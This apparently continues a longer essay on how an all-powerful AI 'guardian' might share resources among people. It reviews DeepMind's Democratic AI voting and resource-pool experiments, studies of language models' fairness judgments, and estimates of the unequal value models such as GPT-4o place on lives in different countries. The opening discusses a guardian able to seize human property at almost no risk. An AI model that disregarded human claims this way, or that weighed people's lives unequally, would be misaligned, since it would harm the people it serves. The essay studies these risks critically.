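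*Dos Capital* doubts that property rights will hold forever on the scale of galaxies when they are hardly secure on Earth. It also argues that if AIs are allowed to own capital, they will earn the best returns and end up with all of it. *AI rights for human safety*, by contrast, argues that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue, because both sides would then gain far more from trade than from war. That argument could hold for AIs and humans of roughly comparable strength, but it gives people little security against a guardian, which could take what they have at almost no risk and may need nothing they produce.

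So if people own galaxies under a guardian, they own them because it chooses to respect their claims. Those claims could still help determine whether Ada or Ben may settle a star, and the guardian could enforce the answer. But the claims would not protect either person from the guardian.

The same reasoning applies to the fortunes people already have. AI 2040 calls massive redistribution politically unrealistic, and the critic agrees. A human government can fairly say that voters would not accept it, but a guardian able to ignore all existing property claims does not have that excuse. If it lets Ben keep his inheritance and use it to buy Ada's stars, it has chosen that result, because it could as easily have given them equal money and held Dworkin's auction.

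## Experiments in which AI systems divided money among people

A guardian that could set aside everyone's existing property would need a rule for dividing resources, and it might look for one that people like. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained an AI to design a rule for sharing the proceeds of a joint investment. People then played for small sums under this rule and a rival one, and voted for the rule they preferred.

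### One round of the investment game

Four people play ten rounds under each rule. In every round, each player receives some coins and privately decides how many to put into a common fund, keeping the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and the rule determines each player's share. One player, chosen at random, always receives 10 coins. The other three receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the group.

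Suppose Ben receives 10 coins, and Ada, Clara and Dan receive 4 each. Ben puts in 5, Ada 4, Clara 2 and Dan nothing, so the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Write c for what a player puts in and C for the total. Write ρ for the fraction of her coins that she puts in, and P for the sum of the four fractions, which is 2 here. Koster and colleagues compared the AI's rule with three others:

- **Strict egalitarian.** Everyone gets 1.6C/4, an equal share of the fund.
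- **Libertarian.** Each player gets 1.6c, her own contribution plus its growth.
- **Liberal egalitarian.** Each player gets 1.6C × ρ/P. This version, which draws on Dworkin's work, holds players responsible for how much of their money they contribute but not for how much they started with.

The table gives each player's payout, followed in brackets by the coins she has at the end of the round, including those she kept.

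| Player | Receives | Puts in | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ben | 10 | 5 | 4.4 (9.4) | 8.0 (13.0) | 4.4 (9.4) |
| Ada | 4 | 4 | 4.4 (4.4) | 6.4 (6.4) | 8.8 (8.8) |
| Clara | 4 | 2 | 4.4 (6.4) | 3.2 (5.2) | 4.4 (6.4) |
| Dan | 4 | 0 | 4.4 (8.4) | 0 (4.0) | 0 (4.0) |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, Dan contributes nothing and ends up with nearly twice as much as Ada, who contributes everything. Each coin a player contributes returns only 0.4 coins to that player, and contributions fell from round to round in the experiment. Under the libertarian rule, each coin returns 1.6 coins to the player who contributed it, so contributions rose, but Ben stays far ahead.

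The liberal egalitarian rule almost closes the gap between Ben and Ada, but it gives Ben little reason to contribute more. Contributing a sixth coin would raise his payout by 1.09, while Dan would gain 2.13 from contributing his first. In line with these incentives, poorer players in the experiment quickly learned to contribute under this rule, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat.

### Training a rule to win votes

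Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate people, using records from about 4,000 earlier participants. They then had another network propose payouts in simulated games. They adjusted this network 10,000 times to win as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other known rules in simulation.

The simulated players voted by a formula based on pilot games, in which people's votes depended most on their payouts relative to the coins they had received. The probability of voting for rule A over rule B was

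p(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.4d)),

where d is the extra payout under A, divided by the player's coins per round and added up over the game. One extra coin raises the probability from 50% to 67% for a player who receives 2 coins a round, but only to about 53% for a player who receives 10. The AI could therefore win more votes by giving a coin to a poor player than to a rich one. Nobody told it to favour the poor, but the voting formula rewarded it for doing so.

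The resulting rule has no formula, but it resembles the liberal egalitarian rule, except that players get almost nothing back unless they put in about half their coins. In the example, Dan would get almost nothing, Ben and Clara would be near the cut-off, and Ada would do well.

| Rival to the AI's rule | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
| --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% (513 of 776) |
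| Libertarian | 60.8% (450 of 740) |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% (951 of 1,744) |
| A rule trained on purely selfish simulated players | 57.2% (421 of 736) |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The human referees were 61 former players who trained for up to an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They were more lenient than the AI with rich players who contributed less than they could, and they gave poorer players too little for generous contributions. They had practised on only a few simulated games, whereas the AI had trained on millions.

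The AI's rule narrowly beat the liberal egalitarian rule because of its votes in the more equal groups. Where the poorer players received only 2 or 4 coins, and the division mattered most, it got 47.4% of the votes, which is not reliably different from half. In the most unequal groups, whose inequality was roughly that of present-day Russia, it got 43.5%, according to Koster and colleagues' preprint.

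The votes also don't show that people thought the AI's rule was fair. In a questionnaire after the vote, the best predictor of a player's choice was which referee they thought would leave them better off. Players were playing for at most £8 and didn't know that one of the referees was an AI. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that players might have preferred a human referee if they had known.

*Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022), a critique of the project, objects to the name "Democratic AI" and calls it essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning. That seems fair, since the players could choose between two referees but could not propose a third. Koster and colleagues say their results don't support "AI government", and they leave decisions about adopting any policy to elected representatives.

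### A minority that nobody needs

The rich player was protected because the poorer players needed his coins. The rule trained on selfish simulated players paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, so the fund shrank and the poorer players suffered too. This gave the poorer players a reason to vote for a rule that kept the rich player contributing.

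People living under a guardian might have no such reason. Suppose the guardian produces 16 coins itself and asks four people to vote on how to divide them. An equal division gives each person 4 coins. Another rule gives Dan nothing and the others 5.33 each. Dan can't respond by withholding a contribution, because the guardian produced all the coins. If people vote for their own gain, this rule beats equal division with 75% of the vote, a larger share than the AI's rule received against any rival.

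In its summary of the experiment, DeepMind notes that the players who started with more were a minority, as wealthier people are in most societies. In other cases the minority may be disabled, or may want something unusual, like the old man who wants to tend his wife's grave. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority, and suggest adding protections to the AI's objective, much as laws protect minorities. Somebody would then have to decide which groups to protect and how strongly, although the majority vote was meant to avoid the need for such decisions.

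Reducing welfare to coins also ignores differences in need. Suppose Ada spends three of her four coins on medicine and puts the last one into the fund. The AI rule's only input is coins, so it treats her like a healthy player who kept three coins for himself, and gives both almost nothing. No player in the experiment had needs of this kind, so we can't tell from the votes whether people would accept such a rule if some of them were ill.

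### A pool that can run dry

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tested an AI on a pool that people could use up, unlike the investment game, which starts afresh each round. The pool starts with 200 units. Each round, the AI offers some of it to four players, who keep what they like and return the rest. The returned units grow by 40%, but the pool is capped at 200, and the game ends if it runs out. If the AI hands out the whole pool every round, players must return five-sevenths of it to keep it from shrinking.

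The AI's objective this time was not votes but the total amount that players kept over 40 rounds. The researchers again trained it on simulated people, then compared it with rules of the form

offer = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × c/C,

where R is the pool, c is what the player returned last round and C is what all four returned. If w is 1, everyone gets an equal offer. If w is 0, offers are proportional to what players returned. A mixed rule sets w at 0.5. Suppose the pool holds 100 units, and last round Ada returned 30, Ben and Clara 10 each, and Dan nothing. The equal rule offers everyone 25. The proportional rule offers Ada 60, Ben and Clara 20 each, and Dan nothing. Dan then has nothing to return, so he is out of the game for good.

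Forty groups of four played under each rule.

| Rule | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four still active | Inequality of what players kept (0 = equal) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | none | just under 0.4 |
| Trained AI | 65% | just over a third | just over 0.2 |

The equal rule produced low inequality mostly because the pool collapsed and nobody got much. Under the AI, players together kept about 150% more than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three rules. When players returned nothing, the AI cut them off, typically for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to bring them back. It also divided the pool more equally when the pool was fuller.

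The researchers used that last observation to write a simpler rule, in which w = (R/200)²². Because the exponent is so high, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. If Dan returned nothing last round, he gets almost nothing from a pool of 100, about 4 units from 180, 15 from 190, and 50, a quarter of the pool, from 200. In a second experiment, this rule produced about the same total as the AI and left players more equal. A retrained AI later produced a higher total than the rule, but again with more inequality.

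Players nevertheless judged the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play with it again. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a guardian's rules to be intelligible. But the instructions explained how the simple rule worked, while they told players under the AI only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Players may therefore have been responding to the explanation as much as to the rule.

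Both policies are generous when the pool is large but become strict with people who return little when it runs low. This strictness makes sense if those people are selfish, since a few rounds without an offer may persuade them to return more. But someone too ill to work would also lose his support, and losing it wouldn't make him able to return anything. A guardian could avoid this by paying for everyone's basic needs first and applying the policy only to the money left over.

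The researchers also checked that the results didn't depend on players' inexperience. When 80 new groups played three games in a row, the total rose from game to game under the AI and fell under the proportional rule. But all the players came from Britain and the United States, and the researchers don't claim that the same policy would work outside the game. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar attempts to design auctions and taxes. A guardian would face something like this game if it shared out a fishery that people could overfish. If its own machines produced the food, it wouldn't need people to return anything, so much of what the AI learned about encouraging them would be irrelevant.

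### Asking language models what is fair

DeepMind trained each of its systems for one game. Language models have no explicit rule for dividing things, so researchers have to infer one from their answers.

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models the questions that 150 people had answered in an earlier study. In one question, four pirates divide ten items. The model plays one of the pirates, who values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to it. It must say whether this share is acceptable.

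A quarter of the treasure's value is $59, so the share is "proportional", meaning that it is worth at least a quarter of the total to the pirate who gets it. It might still fail Dworkin's envy test. If another pirate has the diamond, the radio and the stone bust, which the first pirate values at $101, he would prefer that bundle. But without the diamond it would be worth only $63 to him. The division therefore meets a weaker standard, "envy-free up to one good", which allows envy as long as removing one item from the other bundle would end it.

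| Model | Matches the individual person's answer | Matches the most common human answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-14B | 67.4% | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 62.8% | 81.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.3% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 60.9% | 68.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 60.2% | 69.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 55.7% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.1% | 60.0% |

These figures are low for questions with two possible answers, even allowing for disagreement among people, which prevents any model from matching every individual. Newer models and those better at reasoning did no better. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in the comparison, did worse than the small Phi-4-14B on both measures. Training two of the models on human answers mostly taught them to give the most common answer, which would be a poor way for a guardian to learn what minorities think.

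The models were stricter about fairness than people, in that they were much more likely to accept envy-free divisions and their approval dropped sharply for divisions that met only weaker standards. They also accepted more swaps that made both sides better off, but they almost never accepted one that helped another pirate and left themselves worse off, which people sometimes did. Because the models were judging their own shares, this selfishness is weak evidence of how they would divide things among others. The study also left out need and merit, which would be central to most of a guardian's decisions.

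The strictest standard of fairness, that nobody envies anyone else's share, is sometimes impossible to meet without money. If Ada and Ben both want the only house in a valley, whoever doesn't get it will envy the other. But if the house is worth 100 to each of them, Ada can take it and pay Ben 50, and neither will envy the other. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found that the models they tested couldn't use money this way to reduce inequality, and that the models' divisions generally didn't match what people prefer. Some of the models behaved very differently when they chose from a list of ready-made divisions instead of producing their own, so a test that offered only a list could give a misleading picture of how a model would divide an estate from scratch.

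The wording of a question can also affect how models reason about a division. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4-14B, when they could see every pirate's bundle. The models reasoned about proportionality or envy when asked whether their share was acceptable, but about their own gain when offered a swap. The general pattern of judgments stayed the same when the pirates became siblings or refugees, so what the models were asked to decide affected them more than the story did.

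### Exchange rates between people

In DeepMind's voting formula, a coin for a player with 2 coins counts five times as much as a coin for a player with 10. Anyone can read the formula and object to it. A language model may also count a coin for one person more than a coin for another, but nobody has written down how much more.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) estimates the relative value a model places on different people's lives from its choices between outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries. It fits a curve in which value rises with the logarithm of the number of lives saved, then calculates how many lives in one country are equal in value to one life in another. For example, if the value of saving N lives is 2 ln N in country A and 2 ln N + 1.4 in country B, one life in B is worth e^0.7, or about two, lives in A. By this method, GPT-4o valued lives in the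 United States much less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan.

A guardian that allocated medicine at these rates would be alarming, but the rates result partly from the logarithmic curve. On such a curve, going from one life saved to two adds more value than going from 1,000 to 1,900, which few people would accept as a policy. GPT-4o is also several generations old, so its rates may not hold for current models.

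These exchange rates may not be stable even within one model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models rank countries differently depending on the deployment context, and questions whether a model has a single set of exchange rates. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether a model's choices are coherent about economic content from whether they ignore features that shouldn't matter, such as the letter that labels an option. A guardian whose choices depended on that letter could give a patient a kidney because he was listed as option B.

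A model's choices reflect both its preferences and its mistakes, and *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to separate the two. It also measures aversion to inequality as the number of tokens an agent would give up to narrow the gap between its payoff and another's by one token. Suppose an agent can keep 10 tokens while someone else gets 4, or keep 8 while the other gets 6. The second option gives the agent 2 fewer tokens and narrows the gap by 4, so the agent chooses it only if its aversion to inequality is above 0.5. People could then at least debate whether a value of 0.5 is too low.

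Stated preferences also don't always affect what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) first estimated how models rank outcomes such as saving 1,000 people in a named country from a terminal illness. It then made those outcomes depend on the model succeeding at a task, and reported a gap between the preferences and the behaviour. This is mildly reassuring, since a model that writes essays may not work harder for the people it favours. It is less reassuring for a guardian deciding whether Ada or Ben gets the medicine, because the guardian can act on its preference simply by choosing.
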